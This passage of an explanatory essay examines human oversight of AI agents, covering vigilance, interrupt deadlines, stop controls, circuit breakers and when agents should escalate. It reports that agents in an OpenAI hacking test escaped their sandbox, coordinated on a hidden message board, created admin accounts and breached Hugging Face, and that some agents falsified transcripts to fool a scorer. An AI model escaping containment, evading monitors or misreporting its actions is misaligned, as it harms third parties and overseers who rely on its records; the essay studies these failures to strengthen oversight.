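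Rotation moves people to other tasks before their attention fades. Vigilance research supports this, but rotation makes situation awareness harder to maintain, because each newcomer has to find out what the agent has been doing. If that takes the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators needed, someone who then watches for half an hour spends between a third and a half of their time catching up. Rotation therefore suits streams of separate small decisions better than one long, complicated run.

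Unaided practice is the most direct remedy for fading skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Processing invoices by hand one day a month would take up about 5% of an accountant's working time. In the Polish study, though, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. Either regular practice wasn't enough to protect their skill, or the fall had some other cause.

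Finally, an organisation can assign oversight to someone who doesn't gain from approving the agent's actions. An employee with a target for invoices processed has a reason to click "allow" that a colleague without the target lacks. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for this separation on incentives and cite no trial of it with agents, but many firms already stop the person who requests a payment from approving it. Separating the roles takes a second person's time, and that person may know less about the task. Someone working alone, such as a freelance programmer, can't separate them.

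Mitchell and colleagues make a good case, especially for rotation, planted errors and separate overseers. These measures don't rely on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so they keep working after it has declined. Their proposal to train people to notice their own flagging attention looks weaker, given Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about simple training.

### Will the problem solve itself?

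Some people think the effects are exaggerated and that overseers will adapt, as people did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users judge the results they get, whereas agent users are expected to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also cite self-reports of fading attention and recordings showing reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and they doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The contrast with search engines is convincing. The brain recordings are weaker evidence, because lower connectivity during an easier task doesn't show lasting harm. The Norwegian trial gives the optimists some support on skill, but they have less on attention, since a third of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful over time.

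Others expect better tools to be enough. A human-factors lecture hosted by NASA argues that more automation leads to worse problems when it fails, but that transparency can reduce these problems by supporting situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but object that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display cures the fatigue of a long session. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants stayed active, running tests and inspecting outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. A better display would have to show people which check was missing. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that tools are probably the most effective single remedy, but many unsafe requests still got through even with their best display.

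A third group expects alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that safety rules require oversight now, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They add that training on user preferences can't fix the problem if users prefer answers that make them less sceptical. Even if agents became that reliable, someone would have to establish this before people stopped checking, and doing so would require the same knowledge of the work that overseers risk losing.

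### Do governance roles escape?

Moving people to governance solves the vigilance problem. A policy architect doesn't have to watch a log or answer a prompt every half minute, and can spend a week on a single rule. Bainbridge ended her paper by noting that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers" but do worse when hurried.

*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes call-centre workers who help self-driving vehicles out of unusual situations and lose valuable time working out what has happened. A policy architect investigating an incident also has to work out what happened, but usually has days rather than seconds to do it. The architect also had to know how payment fraud works to write the rule about bank details. People learn that largely by handling payments, which the agent now does for them.

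Today's policy architects can draw on years of doing the work, as the former manual operators did in Bainbridge's time, but their successors may never have processed an invoice. A policy architect's decline could also go unnoticed for longer than an approver's, because a planted error reveals an inattentive approver the same day, while a badly written rule may look fine until a case it misses comes up. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. In the invoice firm, some accountants would have to keep processing invoices by hand, including people hired after the agent arrived.

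## Can a person watch a running agent and interrupt it in time?

An agent keeps acting while the person monitoring it reads and interprets the log, so a slow response can come too late. But with monitoring, nobody has to answer 1,000 approval prompts a day, and a person who follows the whole run may spot a pattern that no single prompt would reveal.

### Four delays and a deadline

To prevent harm, a monitor needs a visible sign of trouble, time to understand it, a stop control that works, and an action that hasn't happened yet or that someone can still undo. Let *n* be the time the monitor takes to notice the agent's first wrong step, *u* the time to understand it, *d* the time to decide what to do, and *s* the time to stop the agent. If the harm becomes permanent a time *T* after the wrong step, the monitor prevents it only if

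*n* + *u* + *d* + *s* < *T*.

If nothing unusual appears in the log, the time a person takes to notice a problem (*n*) has no upper limit. The same is true of the time they take to stop the agent (*s*) if the product has no stop control. In either case, being faster at the other steps makes no difference.

The invoice agent takes an action about every 29 seconds. For a fast case, suppose it changes a supplier's bank details and pays that supplier in its next action, so *T* is 29 seconds. A monitor who reads each line as it appears might need 10 seconds to notice the change, 60 to compare the new account with the old one, 15 to decide and 5 to press stop. That adds up to 90 seconds, so the monitor would stop the agent about a minute after the payment.

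In a slow case, the agent changes the details at 10 a.m. but the firm sends all its payments in one batch at 5 p.m., so *T* is seven hours. The monitor looks at the log once an hour, waits 40 minutes for the supplier to call back, and spends 10 minutes deciding and stopping the agent. That takes at most an hour and 50 minutes. This monitor is far less attentive than the first one, but prevents the loss with over five hours to spare.

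Most people who supervise agents check on them now and then. Suppose a problem will cause harm in *T* minutes, and the supervisor checks every *p* minutes and needs *r* minutes to stop the agent after noticing the problem. Their chance of stopping it in time is (*T* − *r*)/*p*, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. If *T* is 30, *r* is 15 and *p* is 60, the chance is one in four. This assumes they recognise the problem when they see it. If they recognise only half of such problems, the chance drops to one in eight.

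When harm builds up gradually, a late stop can still prevent much of it. An agent that wrongly deletes one email a second will have deleted 90 by the time the first monitor stops it, but the rest of the inbox survives. If the harm comes from a single large payment, stopping the agent afterward prevents none of it.

### More freedom, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in daily use, before the company made automated review the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes or asks something, or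 the user interrupts.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users haven't simply stopped watching. But it amounts to four more interruptions per hundred turns, and experienced users still let 91 of every hundred turns run until the agent stopped by itself. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

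It is harder to tell whether they supervise better, because the study counts how often people interrupted but not how often they should have. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most of these interruptions look like steering, since none of the five leading reasons is specifically about danger, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

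Anthropic also broke down both rates by users' experience, not by whether a session ran on automatic approval, so some of the extra interruptions could come from sessions in which people still approved actions by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving everything. In addition, people who disliked working this way probably gave up long before their 750th session.

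Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic sees this fall as a good sign about the agent, and the rise among experienced customers as a good sign about supervision. Both interpretations could be right, but if a rise and a fall both count as good signs, the interruption rate doesn't measure how well people supervise. A better test would be to plant a harmful step in an automatically approved run and record how many users stop it in time, much as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

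Very short and very long turns are hard to watch for different reasons. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, half the time the monitor in the fast case needed. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Watching one of those closely would take longer than the half hour Bainbridge considered the limit for a display where little happens.

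People also seem to be less involved where the work is harder to follow. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A model estimated these figures and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the pauses it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. When an agent stops itself, the person watching doesn't have to notice the problem or interrupt, but the agent can do this only if it detects that something is wrong.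 Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. This standard is sensible but fairly demanding, because many products don't put people in that position.

### Products that are hard to interrupt

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agent products as it stood at the end of 2025. Agents that operate a web browser gave users some of the fewest chances to step in. Once a user sends a request to Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent, they can't easily steer the agent until it has finished.

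On business platforms, staff set up the triggers, permitted actions and safeguards in advance, and the agent then starts by itself when an email arrives or a database changes. On six platforms (Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit), such agents could complete a task without any human involvement. Someone monitoring one of these agents may not know that a run has begun.

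Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products. They found none in four that run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. This also slows the decision, because a manager who sees one odd line in a log will hesitate to halt every agent in the firm.

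The products also differ in how much they show. Ten provide a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six only summarise the reasoning. Five, including ChatGPT Agent and Opera Neon, have a "watch mode" that lets users follow critical actions live. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who have reached their limit.

Staufer and colleagues drew these findings from documents and didn't test how the products behave. Only four of the developers sent substantive comments on their entries. Some products may have a stop button that the documentation leaves out, and others may have added one in 2026. But a person monitoring an agent is unlikely to find an undocumented stop button within 29 seconds.

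### What happened in two incidents

Agents misbehave often enough to give monitors practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The researcher in Yan's example, whose agent kept deleting her email, was unusually well placed to spot the problem because she knew what she had asked for and saw the agent do something else. Understanding and deciding can't have taken her long either, because she told it to stop. Her order failed because it went to the model as one more instruction, which nothing forced the model to follow. A working stop control has to act on the software that carries out the agent's requests, so that the deletions end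 whatever the model does next.

The second incident involved far more people and much more time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that included the dates when its staff noticed signs of the incident.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did | What they could still prevent |
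|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July alert remained unaware of the board | The whole breach, more than six weeks ahead |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop | The whole breach, two weeks ahead |
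| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July | The whole breach, six days ahead |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | The tests continued | Part of the breach, while it was happening |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | They stopped the tests, investigated and told Hugging Face | Further damage only |

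This case unfolded slowly, and people still missed the deadline. They failed at understanding the problem and deciding what to do. Noticing it wasn't the main obstacle in June, since the security tool raised its alert one day after the agents had taken over the internal service. The responders of 27 June identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the next alert didn't know the board existed. The setting may also have contributed, because signs of hacking look normal in a hacking test.

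IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and wrote that they "should have" in a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

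After 8 July, nobody could have kept up with the agents by reading unaided. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. At ten seconds per item, one person would need about 194 hours to read everything. METR's investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and described those agents as often unreliable.

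The records weren't fully trustworthy either. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made it look in places as if they had run a different command from the real one. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale and meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, but it would also have misled a monitor who relied on those transcripts.

METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI's staff responded, so the dates in the table rest on OpenAI's own account. It is public knowledge, though, that the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July, and that OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July.

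Stopping the models also took time. OpenAI ended the active hacking tests soon after it began to investigate, but the main model behind the attack belonged to a family that was also running elsewhere. Staff reported that all of that family's work had been shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### A rule for when nobody is sure

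OpenAI has since changed how it handles unclear alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of software detecting worrying behaviour, and it pages them at any hour about the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In the inequality, *n*, *u* and *d* should therefore total about an hour. That would have been more than fast enough on 27 June, but it is too slow to stop a payment that leaves after 29 seconds.

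The change of default probably matters more than the half-hour limits. In June the test kept running because staff weren't convinced they had to stop it, whereas under the new rule a test stops unless staff are convinced it is safe. The rule will also stop some harmless work, and staff who have paused several harmless runs may become quicker to declare an alert false.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring software, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The software wasn't running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI reconstructed the incident itself, already knowing what had happened, and METR didn't check the claim. An earlier page wouldn't have been enough by itself, since staff received a warning two weeks ahead and let the test continue.

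### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A good stop control has to do more than end the run, because what agents leave behind can cause trouble after they stop. When OpenAI's responders stepped in, they also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

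A proper stop for the invoice agent would block its next action, withdraw its access to the bank and cancel the payments it has scheduled. If the button only ends the conversation with the model, the 5 p.m. batch may still go out. Firms also need a way to stop one agent or one type of task without stopping everything. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests by type of work, agent or task.

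Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. Programmers do it routinely with version control, which keeps every previous copy of the code, and firms can do it with databases and files by saving regular snapshots. Rollback increases *T*, since a wrong step causes no permanent harm while someone can still reverse it. It works well inside the firm's own systems but poorly beyond them. Restoring a supplier's old account number takes seconds, but it doesn't bring back a payment already sent to the new one. Rollback also can't undo a leak once an outsider has read the file.

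Few actions are of this kind. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, the invoice agent would take eight irreversible actions a day out of 1,000. The estimate is rough, because a model made it from individual actions without information about the whole system, and nearly half of the calls came from software work, where undoing things is unusually easy. An agent that pays people will have a higher share of irreversible actions.

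A firm can also lengthen *T* directly by delaying the irreversible step, which is often easier than finding a faster monitor. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send", and a firm could hold each new payee's first payment until the next day. The supplier would wait slightly longer, but a monitor who had 29 seconds to interrupt the payment would have a day.

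### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a software rule that halts a system when a measured quantity passes a limit. The invoice agent's breaker might trip after 20 payments in an hour, or once the day's total exceeds twice the usual amount. It removes nearly all the human delay in stopping the agent, and it doesn't require a diagnosis of the problem.

Automated trading shows how much a delay in stopping a system can matter. On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital began using new trading software, which its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. In about 45 minutes that server sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it, or about $10 million a minute.

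Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but couldn't quickly find the cause. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk relied on people to watch it and raised no automatic alarm. A breaker tied to the size of the account's positions would have halted the orders while staff were still looking for the faulty server.

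Breakers react only to what they measure, so one fraudulent payment of an ordinary size wouldn't trip the invoice agent's breaker, while the rush at the end of the month might. A limit on each agent can also miss harm that many agents cause together, so a firm with a hundred agents also needs a limit on their combined payments. OpenAI wants to eventually let monitoring software shut down severe cases without waiting for a person to respond.

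After an automatic stop, someone has to decide when to restart the system, which requires understanding what went wrong. OpenAI's responders took the compromised service offline on 5 July and closed the security holes they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. In July, the leaders handling the incident still didn't know about the message board that some of their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

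## When should an agent stop and ask a person to decide?

When an agent asks a person to decide a case, the payment waits for the answer, so that person doesn't face the monitor's 29-second deadline. But someone has to decide in advance which cases the agent should refer.

### The usual triggers

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule that combines the most common triggers. An agent should escalate if any of these conditions holds:

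- its estimated chance of success is below a set threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the action costs more than the agent may spend by itself

Roitman adds safety rules and tasks outside the agent's scope as grounds for escalating. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for how agents contact people, also has the agent ask for help when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) includes novelty and drift, where a run as a whole moves away from its purpose.

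The fraudulent email shows that such a list can easily miss a case. Changing a supplier's bank details costs nothing, and the firm can change them back. If the email looks normal, the agent will be confident. None of the three conditions is met, so the agent will refer the change to a person only if the firm has put bank details outside its scope. The later payment is irreversible, but so is every other payment, and a firm that refers every payment to a person is close to approving every action again.

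### When is a question worth its cost?

Confidence, irreversibility and spending each capture part of a single comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, but the firm also pays *c*. As long as the reviewer never refuses a good action, asking pays when

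*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a bad payment costs the invoice firm $2,000 and each question costs $4 for about five minutes of an accountant's time. If the accountant catches 60% of harmful actions, roughly the rate in Yan's study, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.33%, or one in 300. If the accountant catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the agent should ask only when the chance of harm is above about 1.5%.

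*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who is always right. The agent asks when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. For the invoice firm, that means asking when the chance of harm is above 0.2%. With a real reviewer, who sometimes makes mistakes, this version of the rule will make the agent ask too often.

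A worse reviewer should get fewer questions, but the actions that nobody asks about are still risky. At a 1% chance of harm, each one carries an expected loss of $20. Asking the reviewer who catches 13.6% of frauds would cost $4 and prevent only $2.72 of that loss, so the firm should look for a better check. If a phone call to the supplier costs $12 and catches 95% of frauds, it prevents $19 of the loss.

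Reviewers also refuse good actions, and this has a cost. Let *f* be the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses and *G* the cost of each wrongful refusal. Asking now pays when *pdL* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*)*fG*, which gives a threshold of

*p* > (*c* + *fG*) / (*dL* + *fG*).

If the accountant refuses 8% of harmless payments, and each refusal costs the firm a $50 early-payment discount, *fG* is $4 and the threshold roughly doubles.

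| Reviewer's catch rate | Threshold, ignoring wrongful refusals | Threshold, counting them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 60% | 0.33% | 0.66% |
| 13.6% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

These thresholds treat each question separately, but every extra question can make the reviewer less attentive to the others. Suppose the agent asks 50 questions a day and on average one of them concerns a harmful action, so $2,000 is at stake. If one more question lowers the catch rate for all of them by 0.2 percentage points, the firm loses another $4 in missed harm, raising the cost of asking from $4 to $8. Researchers haven't established how quickly catch rates fall as questions increase, but 0.2 points per question is plausible, since the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell about twelve points between the start of a session and the period after 50 prompts.

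Under the formula, fixed triggers for irreversible or expensive actions also make sense, because these actions have a large *L*. With $200,000 at stake and a 60% catch rate, the agent should ask if the chance of harm is above one in 30,000, which in practice means always. A low-confidence trigger is harder to defend by itself. If misfiling a document costs $5, a $4 question to this reviewer isn't worth asking even when the agent is certain to misfile it.

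### Do agents know when to ask?

Someone has to estimate *p*, and in many designs the agent does it. Before language-model agents existed, researchers studied a version of this problem called *learning to defer*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite early papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) learns to pass some cases to a human expert. It should defer only when the expert is likely to do better on that case, so being unsure isn't a sufficient reason. If the program and the expert would both be guessing, passing the case on takes the expert's time without making a correct answer more likely.

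*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. A weaker model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when that looks worthwhile. In both theory and simulation, how well the method works depends on whether these estimates are well calibrated. For example, when a well-calibrated model estimates a 90% chance of success, it succeeds 90% of the time.

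The eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were often badly calibrated. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either acted on its prediction or escalated. Most prompts also gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. The researchers used these accuracies to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. The estimate was above 100% for two other models, so they would probably escalate most cases even if the rule were never wrong.

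When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide large errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at about 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

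Stating the penalties in the prompt helped, mostly when the model also reasoned at length. A wrong answer was penalized four times as heavily as asking a person, so the right policy was to ask when accuracy was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made the right choice 62.0% of the time by default, 63.9% when the prompt stated the penalties, and 78.8% when it also reasoned first. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes. Further training on worked examples brought the Qwen model to 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on, when the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the score fell to about 84% because the model made one up. The training taught it to apply a threshold, which is easier than judging its own accuracy.

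The invoice agent needs to estimate risk much more precisely than this. To use a threshold of 0.33%, it has to distinguish actions that go wrong once in 1,000 times from those that go wrong once in 100, which it can't do reliably if its estimates may be off by 20 percentage points. The firm would do better to set a rule for the whole category of action based on its own records, such as the share of past bank-detail changes that turned out to be fraudulent.

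Agents also have to notice that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database-query tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted an average of 3.8 necessary facts in each. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" didn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who supplied a fact only if asked about it. The table gives results for two of the four models, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

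| Model and type of task | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

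The fall in solved tasks overstates how badly the agents asked for help, because an agent that missed one fact out of four still failed the task. The share of missing facts they asked about is a better measure, and it is low enough to worry about. GPT models mostly carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, so detecting uncertainty better wouldn't be enough for it. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions, and it improved at asking and at finishing tasks, including tasks of a type it hadn't trained on.

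Having agents ask all their questions at the start wouldn't help much. When Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but couldn't explore the database, its questions covered 11% of the missing facts, compared with 61% when it could explore.

### The handoff

The person who receives a case usually hasn't followed the agent's work. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that the agent send the action it intended to take, the rule that stopped it, and its reasoning about whether the action was allowed. *A2H* also calls for the message to state exactly what the person needs to supply. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) adds the state of the task and the agent's confidence.

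In the bank-details case, the accountant needs the original email with the sender's full address, both account numbers, the supplier's history and the date of the next payment. The agent's reasoning is the least reliable item in the message, because if the email fooled the agent, its explanation will be misleading too. The supplier's phone number should come from the firm's own records.

Designs differ on what the agent does while it waits for an answer. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent stops until someone answers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) allows a question with a few fixed answers and a default that applies if nobody responds in time. This suits a customer-service agent that needs to know which of two orders to cancel. If the request is to change bank details, the default has to be keeping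 the old account. Otherwise, a fraudster could get the change made by emailing when nobody is likely to respond in time, such as on a Friday evening.

An agent can often do useful work while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that continue with unaffected work, look for the answer in old records, and withdraw the question if they find it. The paper shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, since the person can answer while the work continues. The invoice agent could match the rest of the day's invoices while the accountant is on the phone.

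### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars have used escalation on public roads for years. When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer requests but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that the car's software can reject their advice. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles.

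All seven self-driving car companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned in early 2026 refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without those figures, low staffing could mean either that the cars rarely need help or that the staff are very busy.

The companies were more willing to give connection delays, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. These figures don't show how long a person needs to understand an unfamiliar junction. Markey had also asked how long a person takes to begin responding to a vehicle's request. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, gave no figure. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered that the delay shouldn't affect safety, because a truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.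 Aurora's design is sound if the truck can always find somewhere safe to stop. It also doesn't rely on a person taking in the scene within seconds, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators wanted at least a quarter of an hour to understand what their plant was doing.

A quick answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so people at the scene made the same mistake.

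The car was right to ask a person, but the answer made matters worse. The threshold formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that an agent would have acted if it hadn't asked. If the agent would have waited instead, a wrong "yes" or "no" can cause harm that waiting would have avoided. The car in Austin followed dangerous advice, although the companies told Markey's office that their vehicles ignore it.

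### The cases nobody refers

The most serious weakness of escalation is that the person sees only the actions referred to them. If a share *r* of harmful actions reaches the reviewer, who refuses a share *d* of those, the system stops *r* × *d* of all harmful actions. Suppose the invoice agent refers 61% of its harmful actions, a figure borrowed from Opus 4.6's rate for missing facts in database tasks, and the accountant refuses 60% of those. Together they stop 37%. Raising the accountant's catch rate to 90% brings the total to only 55%, because 39% of the harmful actions never reach the accountant.

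An agent that decides for itself when to ask a person is most likely to stay silent when it is confidently wrong, or when hidden instructions have led it to treat a fraud as routine. Some designers therefore put the trigger for asking in separate software. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a layer that checks an agent's interactions against limits written in advance and pauses at human checkpoints, without relying on the agent to restrain itself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also recommends placing tripwires and escalation outside the agent.

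A separate component isn't enough by itself. Cheng and Cheng move escalation into a shared service with its own rules about who decides and how to reach them, but the agent calls that service only if it recognises a condition for asking. The firm therefore has to place the check where a request to change bank details can't bypass it, such as in the software that carries out the agent's requests.

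External triggers also miss some problems. Software can easily recognise an amount, a recipient or a type of action, but it has no simple test for an odd phrase in a supplier's email or a missing definition of "quick". A limit on single payments also fails if the agent pays one large invoice in several parts, unless the software adds them up. An agent may notice such things, and its questions are little burden when they are relevant. These arguments rest mostly on how the triggers are designed, since none of these papers compares the two kinds on the same harmful actions. But the two kinds fail for different reasons, so a firm has good reason to enforce triggers for dangers it can name and let the agent ask about everything else.

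The firm can estimate *r* by having someone check a random sample of unreferred actions, but this can be slow. If one unreferred action in 1,000 is harmful, a person who checks 50 a day will come across a harmful one about every 20 working days.

### When questions pile up

Referred cases also have to wait in a queue. Suppose the accountant can handle six cases an hour but nine arrive. The queue grows by three cases an hour, so after four hours twelve are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours.

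Delays begin well before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. If *λ* cases arrive per hour, the reviewer can handle *μ* per hour, and both arrivals and handling times are random, a standard result in queueing theory gives an average wait of *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)) hours. With three cases an hour, the accountant's average case waits ten minutes. With five an hour, it waits 50 minutes, because a reviewer who is busy most of the day has little spare time to clear a backlog.

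The order in which questions reach the person also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays all the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases, its average loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The simulated person always answered correctly and never got tired, so the improvement with real people is uncertain.

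A substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion.

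City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand. The surge also tied up the hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco later told state regulators about three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

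The average number of requests is a poor guide to staffing for a surge. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides work out at about 34 an hour for each of the 70 assistants on duty in February. If every ride raised one question that took a minute, each assistant would be busy for just over half the hour. If a blackout tripled the questions, each assistant would have 102 minutes of work every hour. Agents that share the same software and meet the same problem will all ask at once.

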